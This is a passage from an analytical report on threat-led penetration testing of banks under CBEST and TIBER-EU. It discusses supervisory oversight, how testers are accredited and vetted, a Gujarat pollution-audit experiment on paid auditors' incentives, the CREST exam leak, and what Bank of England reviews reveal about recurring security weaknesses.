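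There is little evidence on how many officials this work requires. Neither the Bank of England's guide nor the ECB's framework and guide for large banks gives staff numbers for the authorities' teams. The only firm figure is the EU minimum of two people per test, and the rules do not bar them from working on other tests.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) estimates the weekly hours that members of the bank's control team work at each stage. These add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the team's leader and 250 to 530 for each of the other members. The guidance has no estimate for test managers, but the minimum timetable gives some idea of their workload. It includes seven meetings before the attack, twelve weekly updates during it and a feedback meeting afterwards. Test managers also have to assess or approve documents at every stage.

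An authority with 30 firms on a three-year cycle would start ten tests a year. If each test took about a year, ten would be running at any time, and each would need a test manager and an alternate, making 20 positions to fill. One official could hold several of these positions, but would then have less time to challenge each plan. The ECB can share this work by assigning tests of large banks to teams at national authorities.

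### Keeping the test apart from supervision

The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to have different officials manage the test and supervise the bank while the test lasts, to protect the test's secrecy and its value as a learning experience. Authorities that lack the staff or expertise can make an exception. The advice is not binding, because it appears in the regulation's preamble.

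Thornbury's control team knows which of the bank's systems are weakest. It is more likely to discuss them openly and to help the testers if the official at the weekly meeting will not soon decide whether the bank needs tougher supervision.

At the ECB, the test team for large banks belongs to the directorate that carries out on-site inspections, while a separate Joint Supervisory Team supervises each bank from day to day. The separation is only partial because, according to the ECB's guide, test managers consult the bank's supervisors before approving the scope, and the supervisors assess the findings and the remediation plan after the test. Other authorities can choose differently under TIBER-EU, and some involve supervisors throughout while others formally exclude them.

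The ECB warns that a bank's defenders might report the simulated attack to the supervisor as a real incident. A supervisor who had not been told about the test could then start a real response, so the control team has to stop the report before it leaves the bank.

In the UK, supervisors take part from the beginning, and a bank that receives a CBEST letter replies to its own supervision team. The team knows the bank's business, which helps it notice when something is missing from the test's scope. However, the bank must reveal its weaknesses to the people who will later judge it.

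Separating test managers from supervisors can only delay when supervisors in the EU see the findings. The European Commission even asks test managers to work closely with supervisors on the test summary and the remediation plan, so that supervisors interpret the results correctly. The Commission's case for separation is plausible, but it offers no evidence that separate teams run better tests than mixed ones.

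### A bank that narrows the scope

Suppose Thornbury knows that its software for approving large payments is badly protected. Supervisors have already chosen payments as the service to test, so the bank can't remove payments from the test. But the bank proposes which systems to include, and it could leave out the approval software on the grounds that staff can also approve payments by phone.

Thornbury has to justify its choice of systems. CBEST also requires the test to cover the service's processes and systems from end to end, unless all parties agree otherwise. These rules help only if someone on the supervisors' side knows how the bank normally approves large payments and asks why the scope leaves out the software. The testers might notice the gap and report it, but the bank often hires them while the scope is still under discussion, so they may not know what the bank considered and then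 dropped.

A bank in the EU has more room to do this, because it also proposes the functions to test. The authority can reject its reasons for leaving out a critical function, but the bank writes the list of critical functions, so it doesn't have to explain leaving out a service it has never classed as critical. The ECB accepts that banks describe their functions at different levels of detail, so a bank could also hide a weak service under a broad heading. Officials who know the bank and its competitors are the best protection against both practices, so test managers have good reason to consult the bank's regular supervisors.

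In a TIBER-EU test, the testers are allowed to use any part of the bank's infrastructure as a route to a flag, including systems left out of the scope. But they will have no flag to capture in those systems, so they may never test them.

### A leak to the defenders

In the second week of the attack, Thornbury's defenders find the testers on an employee's laptop and disconnect it from the network. Either the defenders found them through skill or someone warned them about the test.

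The bank's control team must tell supervisors immediately if it suspects that word of the test has leaked. The Bank of England's guide sets no specific penalty for a leak. In the EU, the test manager has to refer a breach of secrecy to the authority or consider whether the test can still qualify for an attestation. The ECB warns that a bank may not receive an attestation if it improperly tells its defenders about the test. There is no such penalty if the defenders discover the test themselves. A bank may tell someone outside the control team about the test if it has strong reasons and the test manager agrees beforehand.

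It is hard to tell whether the defenders found the testers through good detective work or because someone leaked the test. In a European test, the defenders' report and the computer logs it cites can help. If analysts started to search for an intruder before any alert appeared, or went straight to the one laptop that the testers were using, the test manager should ask why. The explanation could be innocent, such as a call from an employee who noticed something suspicious. A test manager who could not follow the technical evidence would have to rely on the bank's account.

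This evidence also comes late, because the defenders write their report only after the attack. If the evidence reveals a leak, the authority can refuse the attestation, but it cannot recover the weeks in which the defenders were on their guard.

### A report with the details removed

The bank passes the testers' report on a CBEST test to supervisors after removing personal data and technical details. The Bank of England's guide is not entirely consistent about how much to remove. Under one passage, control teams should share documents "unredacted (unless otherwise required)", and the guide's standard clauses rule out unnecessary redaction. The most sensible reading is that banks should remove only personal data and details that supervisors do not need. Removing these is sensible because an attacker who obtained a collection of full reports would learn how to break into many of Britain's most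 important financial firms.

But supervisors lose information they might need. Suppose the full report explains that the testers took over an approver's account because one of Thornbury's servers still accepted an outdated login method, while the version sent to supervisors mentions only a weakness in the login process. The supervisors can see how far the testers got, but not whether other servers have the same flaw or whether the proposed repair would fix it.

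Supervisors can ask for the supporting information, question the testers at the review workshop, or compare the report with the two assessments that the bank cannot vet. These checks make it harder for a bank to use a security rule to hide a serious problem. But someone still has to notice that an important detail is missing, which again takes technical knowledge.

In the EU, by contrast, test managers receive the testers' full report unless they ask for a version without sensitive information. The authority therefore decides how much detail it holds, which gives it more control than UK supervisors have. An authority that keeps the full reports has to protect them as carefully as the banks do.

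### Other ways to divide the work

An authority could employ the attackers itself. They would report directly to it, and no bank would choose them or edit their findings. The ECB already sends its own inspectors into banks, so this is plausible. The ECB worries that a bank's own employees, when used as testers, know too much about its defences and may be less open about the test. Both problems would be less serious with officials.

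A supervisor that ran the test itself would still face the shortage of skilled attackers, and would also take on the risk of the attack. At present, the bank is responsible for the test and for any damage it causes. If the supervisor's testers crashed Thornbury's payment system, the supervisor would have caused the kind of disruption it is supposed to prevent, and would then have to judge how well the bank handled it. Its test managers would also have to challenge their own colleagues' plans.

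STAR-FS, the lighter UK scheme, gives supervisors less control because the firm manages the test itself. It also takes less of their time, so they can use it for firms that would not justify a full CBEST test. But they have fewer chances to object while the test is running, and may learn about a leak only if the firm mentions it. If a firm starts a test itself, they still want a say in the scope before they accept the result, which suggests that they consider the scope too important to leave entirely to the firm.

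UK supervisors can also choose an outside expert themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA and the FCA can obtain a report on a firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant, a lawyer or a technology consultant. The regulator can appoint this person directly or make the firm appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved, and the firm pays in either case.

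A direct appointment avoids two weaknesses of CBEST, because the firm neither selects the expert nor controls what the regulator receives. But a skilled person usually works openly, reading documents and interviewing staff. A reviewer could establish that Thornbury's helpdesk has a sound rule for resetting passwords, but not whether staff would follow it when a convincing stranger called.

A regulator might try to combine the two methods by appointing the testers for a covert attack. The bank would still need a control team to keep the secret, supply leg-ups and stop the attack in an emergency, so it would keep much of its day-to-day control but lose the power to choose who attacks it. Supervisors could also appoint a skilled person after an ordinary CBEST test, for example to check Thornbury's helpdesk if they doubted that the bank had fixed it.

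## How testers are accredited, and where accreditation fails

Banks struggle to judge how good their testers are, because when testers fail to reach a target, the reason may be strong defences or weak testers. Clumsy testers can also damage live systems. Banks and supervisors therefore want some proof of skill before testers begin a simulated attack.

Accreditation applies to a company and covers matters such as its procedures, staff and protection of clients' data. Certification applies to a person who has passed an examination. For each test, the bank vets the company and the people it proposes to send. CBEST relies mostly on accreditation and certification, while EU law relies mostly on vetting.

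### Who approves companies for CBEST

The Bank of England's guide is inconsistent about who accredits companies. According to one passage, the Bank runs the accreditation process, and the minimum criteria require providers that the Bank has accredited. Elsewhere, the guide calls CREST, the industry body, "the CBEST accreditation body".

Most likely, CREST does much of the assessment and the Bank of England makes the decision. In describing GBEST, a similar scheme for UK government departments, CREST refers to companies "approved by the Bank of England for CBEST", which it would probably not say if it made the final decision. The roles are easy to confuse because CREST's website invites companies to apply and also holds the register of approved ones. A bank looking for testers deals with CREST and may never notice the Bank of England's role.

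A company needs CREST membership as well as the Bank's approval. CREST assesses applicants on their operating procedures, the security and development of their staff, their approach to testing, and their data security. Members must follow its codes of conduct and ethics.

The Bank reviewed CREST's procedures and codes and added requirements for the financial sector. Its guide for participating firms doesn't explain what officials check when a company applies, so it is hard to tell how far the Bank's approval depends on CREST's work.

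CREST helped to write the standards for testers. They build on the standards its member companies already had to meet, according to *CBEST*, CREST's web page about the scheme. Private Banker International reported that Digital Shadows, a threat intelligence company, also worked on the new standards. Before CBEST, commercial intelligence providers had no accreditation standards backed by an enforceable code of conduct.

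CREST now also accredits companies for this work outside CBEST. In March, it opened applications for updated accreditations in threat intelligence and threat-led penetration testing (CREST, 2026). It also has optional requirements for companies that use AI in penetration tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

### The people who sign off the work

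No company can get CBEST accreditation without certified staff. CREST sets examinations for three roles:

- The **Threat Intelligence Manager** leads the analysts who study likely attackers.
- The **Simulated Attack Manager** runs the test, and has to know about penetration testing, project management and the risks to live systems.
- The **Simulated Attack Specialist** has long experience of the attack techniques themselves.

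CREST developed the two attack certificates with regulators and industry, and the regulators have accepted the exams as proof of skill. Certificate holders must sign off all the main activities and documents. Thornbury, the fictional British bank, can email CREST to check that a certificate is genuine.

The Simulated Attack Manager also assesses the bank's defenders after the attack and vouches for the evidence and the scores. Supervisors therefore depend heavily on one person's competence and honesty, but the examination tests only competence.

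### How the EU vets testers

The European Commission's rules set criteria for companies but create no register of approved ones. The bank's control team checks each candidate against the criteria and records the result. The bank must show the evidence to the authority's test managers before it signs a contract. If the authority thinks that a company doesn't meet the criteria, the bank can't hire it.

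| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | At least 5 years in threat intelligence | At least 5 years in penetration testing and red team testing |
| Other staff | At least one person with 2 years' experience | At least two people with 2 years' experience each |
| Company's references | At least 3 earlier assignments | At least 5 earlier assignments |
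| Assigned team's combined record | At least 3 earlier assignments | At least 5 earlier assignments |

Both kinds of company must also carry insurance against misconduct and negligence, and give the bank detailed CVs and copies of certificates. The European Commission asks for certificates that are appropriate by "recognised market standards" but doesn't name a certifier, so certificates from CREST or another body could count.

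The testers' skills must range from writing software that exploits flaws to tricking staff and breaking into buildings. They should know the bank's business and be able to write a clear report. The Commission also warns banks that skill in ordinary penetration tests is not enough.

Other criteria deal with conflicts of interest. Threat intelligence staff may not help to defend the bank at the same time, or sell it other services that could compromise them. One company may supply both the intelligence and the attack, but it must keep the two teams separate, and the analysts may not report to the testers. Otherwise the analysts might write scenarios that suit the testers' favourite techniques.

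The EU's criteria apply to the team that will do the work, so a company can't win a contract by citing experts who will be busy elsewhere. But years of experience and references are only rough signs of skill. Five clients may all have given good references because their tests were easy. CREST's examinations measure skill more directly, and every bank can rely on the same result. An EU bank has to judge candidates for itself, perhaps once every three years, although the test managers who review its choice will have seen more candidates.

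### Banks that test themselves

CBEST testers must come from an independent company. In the EU, a bank that is allowed to use its own employees as testers must still hire external testers for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, and so do employees of a technology company in the same group.

A team of internal testers needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the bank or its group's technology company for the previous 12 months. This presumably stops a bank from hiring a freelance tester for a few weeks and counting the test as internal. The bank must have a written policy on the testers' training, competence and conflicts of interest, and must make sure the test doesn't take too many people away from its everyday defences. It must disclose that it is using internal testers when it sets up the test, and again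 in the testers' report and the final summary.

When the authority decides whether to approve a bank's internal testers, it considers the same criteria as for external ones. Internal testers can therefore be just as experienced, and they already know the bank's systems. But they depend on the bank for their whole salary, while an outside company has other clients.

### A client that chooses and pays

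External testers also depend on the bank. Thornbury picks its testers from the CREST register, negotiates the price, and can hire a different company next time, so testers who want more work have a reason not to embarrass the people who hired them.

Testers could weaken a test without lying. They could abandon a promising route a little early, ask for fewer leg-ups than they need, or rate a serious weakness as moderate. These choices are hard to detect because skilled, honest testers also abandon routes and disagree about ratings.

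The supervisor's oversight and the duty to report manipulation make this harder, and because the test has no pass mark, Thornbury has less to gain from a flattering report. It also has a strong interest in finding its weaknesses before criminals do. But the executives who hire the testers may also be responsible for the bank's security, in which case a bad result would hurt them personally.

These arguments don't show how often testers go easy on a client, and the Bank of England and the European Commission give no figures. The evidence is better for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who were also chosen and paid by the companies they audited.

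### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited three times, took samples and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether a different arrangement would make the reports more accurate.

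The auditors already had to meet fairly strict standards. They worked in teams of four with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificates of auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

But the market rewarded cheap reports. A thorough audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees (about $430 to $850 at the time), and textile plants, which were most of the plants studied, were at the expensive end. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the samples. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't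 produce accurate reports at a profit.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
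- Technical staff from other institutions repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. The study calls these "backchecks".
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

The study also compared auditors' reports with independent measurements of what was coming out of the chimneys. Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of particulate readings just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it). The independent measurements put only 19% there, and most of the true readings were higher. Under the new system, auditors placed 39% of readings in that range, against 14% in the independent measurements.

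The new system therefore greatly reduced false reporting but didn't eliminate it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the project, reports that auditors became 80% less likely to submit a false reading. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28%, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

A separate part of the experiment raised the number of official inspections at some plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors found more violations, but in a preliminary analysis Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution. They attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a costly penalty.

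In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor an official can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### What carries over to security testers

Under the old system, the plants' auditors had degrees and certificates and faced a limit on repeat business, yet many of them still misreported. They apparently knew how to do the job, since they often performed well as consultants. Certification can likewise show that testers are able to find a bank's weaknesses, but it gives them little reason to report those their client would rather not hear about.

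The experiment doesn't show that security testers behave the same way, because the settings differ. A pollution auditor in Gujarat knew which number would please the client, and a threat-led test has no such number. A plant's pollution mostly harms other people, while a bank is itself badly harmed when criminals find a weakness first. Gujarat's regulator treated its review of audit reports as mostly a formality, whereas a CBEST supervisor attends workshops and weekly meetings.

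The size of the auditors may also matter. Duflo and colleagues studied small private audit firms. They suspected that the engineering colleges and similar institutions that audit the largest plants misreport less because they have more reputation to lose, but they had no data on these institutions. The few companies that can run a test attack on a large bank may care about their reputations in the same way. It is reasonable to expect less distortion than in Gujarat, but we can only guess how much less.

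The experiment also doesn't establish which of its remedies worked. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and added the accuracy bonus a year later. A supervisor that copied only one remedy couldn't count on the same result.

Supervisors could assign testers to banks at random from the accredited companies that have the right skills, are available and don't already work for the bank. Thornbury would lose the right to choose the people it trusts with its secrets, and would probably want a veto for good reasons, such as an earlier dispute. But an unrestricted veto would let it choose its tester again.

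Central payment would also be fairly simple to arrange. Banks could pay the supervisor, which would pay the testers. Tests differ so much in scope that the supervisor would have to set a price for each one. With a single fixed fee, testers would lose money on the largest banks and might cut corners there, much as the cheap auditors in Gujarat seem to have done.

Repeat measurements are the hardest part of emissions testing to copy. A second team can check a chimney a week later because its emissions will usually be much the same. After a threat-led test, the defenders know what happened and the bank has started its repairs, so a second team would be attacking a different target. Supervisors could instead have another company study the first team's records or, while the attack is still secret from the defenders, try one route the first team abandoned.

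Duflo and colleagues also discuss a suggestion by the economic theorist Rahman (2012) to plant an error and see whether the monitor reports it. For example, a shop owner could put an extra $20 in the till and wait for the cashier to mention a surplus. They thought this would be impractical for pollution, since the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more.

A bank's control team could plant a password that looks valuable but opens nothing. If the testers found it and left it out of their report, supervisors could ask why. But testers look for a way to reach their flags, not for every flaw, so failing to find the password would prove very little.

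### An accreditor that answers to its members

CREST has a conflict of interest of its own, because the companies it assesses pay its membership fees and elect its executive. CREST's *Script Bulletin* (2021) reports that members of its British branch elected three new people to the executive that June, from the security companies SECFORCE and Commissum and from IBM UK. The branch's chair, Rob Dartnall, welcomed them as "representing and reflecting both member and industry interests". Banks that rely on the certificates can vote for the executive only if they are members.

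Members could want lower standards so that more of their staff pass the examinations, or overly high standards to keep out new competitors. Either would be bad for banks, and overly high standards would also make a shortage of testers worse.

Ian Glover, then CREST's president, told the journalist Muncaster in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that every member pays the same fee, whatever its size, and that CREST chose this rule at the start to help avoid conflicts of interest. Expelling a large member would therefore cost CREST no more in fees than expelling a small one, but the rule doesn't address interests that all members share.

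The Bank of England is a better safeguard than CREST because it doesn't depend on testers' fees, has added its own requirements to CREST's, and can refuse to approve a company that CREST has accepted. How much this protects banks depends on how closely the Bank checks companies, and its guide has no figures on those it has turned down or removed.

An outside body could also check the accreditor. The SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff, suggested to Muncaster that reputable organisations should accredit certification bodies and audit them often. CREST would then face the kind of inspection it carries out on its members.

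### The leaked exam material

In August 2020, hundreds of files about CREST's certificates in testing infrastructure and web applications appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. These certificates are separate from the three used in CBEST. Some of the files carried the branding of NCC Group, a large security company and member of CREST.

CREST at first played the matter down, saying that most of the files were a member's internal training material and that the few pieces of examination material were old and no longer in use (Computing, *NCC Group's internal training data*). It nevertheless updated the examinations and appointed an investigator with no earlier connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, also took part.

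The investigation lasted a year. The investigator found content that caused concern in 25 of about 400 files. These included revision notes, training material and "brain dumps", in which candidates write down what they remember of an examination. He interviewed 22 people in confidence and ordered a review of NCC Group's training material.

CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had discussed the examinations improperly, and someone else had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. The case fell short of the threshold for expulsion, so CREST imposed new security and process requirements on the company instead.

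NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements but stressed that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew of or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

The affair therefore proved that people had recorded confidential examination material, but not that anyone had earned a certificate by cheating. CREST saw no anomalies that pointed to cheating, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*. That is some reassurance, but a candidate who passed narrowly only because of the notes would look like any other candidate who narrowly passed.

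The delay is more worrying, because the breaches took place at least six years before the investigation, which began only after an unidentified person put the files online. If CREST's own checks missed this case for so long, they could have missed others.

The case also showed the weakness of a body that judges its own members. Mark Turner, who chaired CREST's British branch, was a director at NCC Group and stepped aside from the investigation. But the panel that reviewed the investigator's findings and recommended a response came from CREST's elected executive, so NCC Group's competitors were judging the company. They might have gained from a harsh penalty, or preferred a mild one in case their own staff had done the same. Glover called the outcome "entirely proportionate".

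Outsiders can't easily check that. CREST published a statement and its conclusions, but kept the investigator's full report confidential because of how he had collected the evidence. *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021), from the Pwnie Awards, a satirical prize for the security industry, called the investigation "botched". Promising witnesses confidentiality probably helped get them to talk, but CREST could still have let an independent panel read the full report and decide on the penalty.

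Besides updating the examinations, CREST promised clearer guidance on what companies may do when they train candidates. It also began adding declarations about training material to its accreditation process. A declaration makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance later, but CREST would still have to detect a false one.

### Staff without the certificates

An honestly run exam doesn't help if the person who passed it does little of the work. CBEST accreditation requires a company to employ certified people, who must sign off the main documents, but the guide doesn't require every tester to hold a certificate. At Thornbury, a certified manager could approve an attack plan that less experienced colleagues had written and would carry out.

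That is reasonable, since junior testers have to learn somewhere, but it becomes a problem when the manager oversees several tests at once and signs off work without checking it. The Bank of England evidently considers the risk real, because it tells firms to alert supervisors if they suspect that a provider is using "non-CBEST or otherwise underqualified staff". It gives no examples or figures, so the warning isn't evidence that the practice is common.

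Thornbury can protect itself by naming the testers in the contract, checking their certificates, and asking to approve any replacement. The EU's rules provide part of this protection, because the experience criteria apply to the assigned team and the bank must keep documents showing that the team meets them. The rules are weaker once the test has begun, because the testing company could replace an experienced tester halfway through and the bank would have to notice.

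The control team and the supervisor's specialists can also judge the testers by their work. At a weekly meeting, they can ask why an attack route failed and what the testers tried next. A tester who only knows how to run standard tools will struggle to answer.

### When too few companies qualify

To use the EU's exception for shortages, a bank has to show that it couldn't find a fully qualified provider and record how it will deal with the added risk. The authority can still block the contract.

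The exception applies to the requirements for certificates, insurance, references and years of experience. A less experienced team must still clean up after the attack and is still banned from deliberately interrupting critical functions.

Some gaps matter much less than others. A team with four earlier assignments instead of five is probably almost as good, and the bank could add an experienced adviser. But the exception also covers the criteria on conflicts of interest, so a bank could ask to use a threat intelligence provider whose staff also help to run its defences, on the grounds that nobody else was available. An adviser wouldn't solve that problem, because the provider would be helping to test its own work. The Commission's rules don't rank the criteria, so the authority has to decide which gaps matter more.

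The criteria may add to the shortage by keeping out new companies, which can't supply references until somebody hires them. The effect is probably modest, because new companies can get references from other penetration tests and red team exercises, including those for clients outside finance.

A shortage of testers makes it easier for honest ones to displease a client, because other banks are waiting to hire them. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, competed on price for plants that could easily go elsewhere. But a shortage would also make Gujarat's solution of random assignment harder to copy, since a supervisor can't assign testers at random if only one qualified company is free.

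## What the test results show about banks' security

In its 2025 review of CBEST tests, the Bank of England wrote that the scheme "continues to deliver strong assurance". Assurance means justified confidence, and a test can justify confidence in some things but not others.

Suppose testers at Thornbury, the invented British bank, take over the account of an employee who approves large payments. This is good evidence of a weakness because they exploited it on live systems. Supervisors would also need a scale to measure Thornbury's security and compare it with other banks or with its own last test. They could not show that the test made Thornbury more secure unless they knew what would have happened without it. Nor could they prove that Thornbury is safe, because no test lasting a few months can rule out every other way in.

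The published results are strong evidence that the tests find real weaknesses, but they don't reliably show how secure the banks are. No published study appears to show that the tests prevent incidents. *Varying shades of red* (2019), the Financial Stability Institute's comparison of national schemes, claims less for the tests than the Bank of England does. It describes them as useful for identifying potential weaknesses, which an effective remediation plan then has to address.

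### What testers found in 13 assessments

The Bank of England's 2025 review covers 13 assessments and sorts the weaknesses that testers exploited into five groups:

- systems that firms had set up inconsistently or not updated, and sensitive data without strong encryption
- weak or badly stored passwords, and accounts with more access than their users needed
- monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or the theft of data
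- networks with too few internal barriers, for example between live systems and those used by software developers
- staff who fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling.

Few of these call for a brilliant attacker, and the Bank itself describes some of the gaps as "foundational".

For the first time, the Bank also matched the testers' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. It counted 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, stealing a password or moving to another system. The catalogue contains fewer than 20 tactics, so the total presumably counts each success separately. A single attack that led from a deceptive email to Thornbury's payment software could add half a dozen, so the 36 successes at an average firm are not 36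 separate weaknesses.

The Bank doesn't say how often the testers failed. Thirty-six successes would be alarming if the testers made 40 attempts at each firm, but if they made 400, the defences held most of the time. The Bank also doesn't say how many successes followed a leg-up, or how many the defenders noticed. There is no earlier count to compare with this one, and a higher number next year could just mean that the tests were larger.

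The Bank of England's 2023 review gives a more balanced picture because it lists defences that worked as well as gaps. At some firms, testers could not crack the passwords. Some security teams drove out attackers before they could affect an important service. The Bank gives no figures, but it reports that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers, which suggests that the tests can distinguish strong defences from weak ones. The 2025 findings list only weaknesses that testers exploited, so they would look bad even in a year when most defences held.

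### The same weaknesses each year

Many of the 2025 findings also appear in the 2023 review and in the Bank of England's 2024 review.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords that intruders can find | In internal repositories | On internal file shares and external platforms | In spreadsheets and open file shares |
| Accounts with too much access | Staff and automated accounts | Administrator accounts | Administrator and service accounts |
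| Poorly separated networks | Corporate networks | "Flat" networks; development and live systems not kept apart | Critical systems; development and live systems not kept apart |
| Weak monitoring | Missing or short-lived logs | Badly tuned detection tools; data theft missed | Badly tuned detection tools; data theft missed |
| Staff and public information | Technical details in job adverts | Deceptive messages; details in job adverts | Deceptive messages; details in job adverts; lax helpdesks |

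The Bank sorted its findings into six groups in 2023 and five in the later reviews, but this reflects a change in sorting, not progress. Encryption, for example, had its own group in 2023, was missing from the 2024 findings, and returned in 2025 as part of another group.

Some findings change from year to year. In 2024, the Bank reported that some firms detected the testers but could not contain them, and that intruders could sometimes read the messages staff used to coordinate their response. Neither problem is on the 2025 list. Firms may have fixed them, or the problems may not have been among that year's most significant findings.

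In *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Rowe quotes Carl Hunt, a director of the resilience consultancy Beyond Blue, who was struck by how many of the problems had lasted for years. The most obvious explanation is that firms repair them slowly or badly. The Bank of England gives this some support in the 2025 review, where it warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place and that gaps such as poor control of user accounts often cause vulnerabilities to recur. The Bank is well placed to judge because it sees firms' remediation plans, but it doesn't say how many findings from one test turned up again in the same firm's next test.

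The firms may also be different each year. The reviews don't name them, and only the 2025 edition gives the number of assessments. If none of the 13 firms had taken part in 2023 or 2024, slow repairs after earlier tests could not explain the repeated findings. The repetition would still be discouraging, because firms tested in 2025 could have read in the 2023 review what testers were finding at other firms.

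A third possibility is that testers keep looking for the same faults. In all three reviews, they mainly imitated state-backed attackers, organised criminals and insiders. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (2019), by Hielkema and Kleijmeer, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), adds that testers may favour certain approaches because of their experience in earlier tests, sometimes unintentionally.

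The Bank of England now strongly encourages firms to change testers between CBEST tests, and supervisors will ask for an explanation if a firm doesn't. A new tester may try methods that the previous one neglected. But real attackers have favourite methods too. In its contribution to the 2025 review, the National Cyber Security Centre describes how the criminal group Scattered Spider persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords. If testers target the helpdesk every year because criminals do, repeated findings about it are useful.

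Large firms also keep creating the same kinds of faults. They hire staff who choose weak passwords, and they add new systems and forget about old ones. Thornbury could fix everything the testers found and still have another password stored in a different spreadsheet three years later.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the published reviews don't show how much each one contributes. Supervisors could find out by comparing two tests of the same firm, preferably by different testers. For each weakness in the second test, they would record whether it was new, the firm had failed to fix it, or the firm had fixed it in one place but not in others. They already receive the reports and track the repairs, so they could publish the totals without naming anyone.

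### When firms score themselves

In the 2025 review, firms rated their own threat intelligence (how well they collect and use information about attackers) above target in every area. Yet in the same round of tests, attackers got through with stolen passwords and calls to the helpdesk.

The two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Thornbury's analysts might know exactly how Scattered Spider deceives helpdesks and write an excellent report about it. The bank would then deserve a good score for collecting intelligence, but it would still be easy to break into if nobody changed the helpdesk's rules.

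The scores suggest such a gap. Firms gave themselves their highest marks for day-to-day intelligence work and their lowest for planning, which includes deciding what intelligence the business needs. The Bank concludes that some intelligence may not match those needs. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on the firms' own assessments.

There are other reasons not to read much into the scores. The review doesn't say who set the targets, and low targets would be easy to beat. Day-to-day intelligence work was one of the two weakest areas in 2023 and 2024 but the strongest in 2025. Firms may have improved a great deal in a year, but different firms may have taken part, or firms may have rated themselves more generously. The 2025 review describes the results as self-assessed and doesn't report how far the intelligence providers disagreed with the firms' ratings when they challenged them.

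Better evidence about self-assessment would compare a firm's opinion of a defence with a test of that defence. Rob Wassink, a test manager at DNB, describes a similar comparison in the Dutch Association of Insurers' interview *We always work with code names* (about 2022). He regularly saw audits in which a firm's basic security appeared to be in order, after which testers took its "crown jewels". An audit is usually more independent than a self-assessment, so his observation is a reason for caution about any review that relies on documents and interviews.

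FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share information about threats, has noticed a similar drop. Firms are used to fairly high marks when their security programmes are rated as a whole, but a score of 45% to 55% is not unusual when they first measure their defences against actual attack techniques. FS-ISAC was promoting its own index, and the two ratings use different scales, so the gap does not measure how much firms overrate themselves.

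None of this shows that firms are dishonest. Thornbury's security chief may sincerely report that the bank bans passwords in spreadsheets, because the ban exists, but the testers find out whether staff obey it. Self-assessment is much cheaper than a simulated attack and can establish that a firm has a policy, a budget and someone in charge, but Gracie conceded in 2014 that it cannot establish that the defences work.

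### Few published results in Europe

The ECB and the EU's national central banks publish less about their test results than the Bank of England does. The ECB's news item *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (April 2023) gives a total but no findings. The ECB still used the figure "more than 100" in September 2024, so the figure doesn't show how many tests took place in between. There appears to be no European equivalent of the CBEST reviews, which group weaknesses and compare them across firms.

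Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that by October 2019 every institution that the Netherlands classed as critical to its financial system had taken a test and was due to take a second by 2021. Denmark's tests began in January 2019, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's web page *TIBER-DK/TLPT*, which describes their purpose but not their results. The Deutsche Bundesbank refers to "a number of tests" in Germany since 2020.

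The number of tests will grow now that DORA has made them compulsory. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) summarises a March 2026 seminar at which an official said that around 80 banking groups had been notified that they must take one. Another official, describing Denmark's experience, said that the tests had improved resilience at the technical, organisational and strategic levels, but the summary gives no figures to support this. Officials who run a programme can observe its effects directly, but they also have a reason to judge it favourably.

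The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, counts TIBER among the Netherlands' "market-leading practices" in its *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025). The reviewers came from other countries' authorities, which gave them some independence. Their praise is a professional opinion about how well the Dutch designed the scheme. They based it on a questionnaire that the Dutch authorities completed and on discussions with those authorities, not on a comparison of tested and untested firms.

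### Whether tests prevent incidents

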